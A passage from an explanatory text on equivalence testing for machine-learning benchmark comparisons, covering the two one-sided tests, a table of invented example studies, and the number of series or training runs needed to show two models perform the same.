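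$$\frac{\bar d + M}{\text{SE}} > t \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\bar d - M}{\text{SE}} < -t,$$

where SE is the standard error of the average differential and *t* is the one-sided 5% threshold, about 1.65 in large samples. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*M* and *M*. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on one side.

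The next table applies a margin of 1% to four invented studies, all with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between series.

| Series | Average gain | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.2% | −0.08% to 2.48% | 0.13% to 2.27% | Undecided |
| 200 | 0.2% | −0.36% to 0.76% | −0.27% to 0.67% | Practically equal |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.15% to 0.65% | 0.19% to 0.61% | Significantly different, but practically equal |
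| 200 | 1.9% | 1.34% to 2.46% | 1.43% to 2.37% | Different by more than the margin |

Neither of the first two studies found a significant difference, but only the second is evidence of a tie. Showing a tie also takes many series. For two models that are truly equal, the power formula applies with the margin *M* in place of δ and 2.93 in place of 2.80. With a margin of 1% and a standard deviation of 4 points, 80% power requires 138 series.

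Varshavskiy and colleagues distinguish evidence that two methods perform the same from inconclusive results. They call a method "better" or "worse" if the test is significant and the effect exceeds a margin, "same" if the equivalence test succeeds, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Their margin is the typical change in score when they reassemble the same kind of synthetic series with another random seed. This avoids a subjective choice, but a noisier benchmark gets a wider margin, so two methods can more easily be rated the "same". A margin based on what users would notice does not have that problem.

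Knopov and Shvai calculated how many training runs an equivalence test needs. In an earlier study, Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The average AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33. If runs varied as much as they did in that study, two runs per method would establish equivalence only about 3% of the time, even if the methods were identical. Reaching 80% would take 12 runs per method. As with any test on a shared benchmark, the result would apply only to those test data.

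The estimate that 12 runs are needed is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 3,542, because the variation was estimated from only four runs. Knopov and Shvai suggest running a small pilot first and planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance, since planning with the pilot's variance estimate itself often leads to too few runs.
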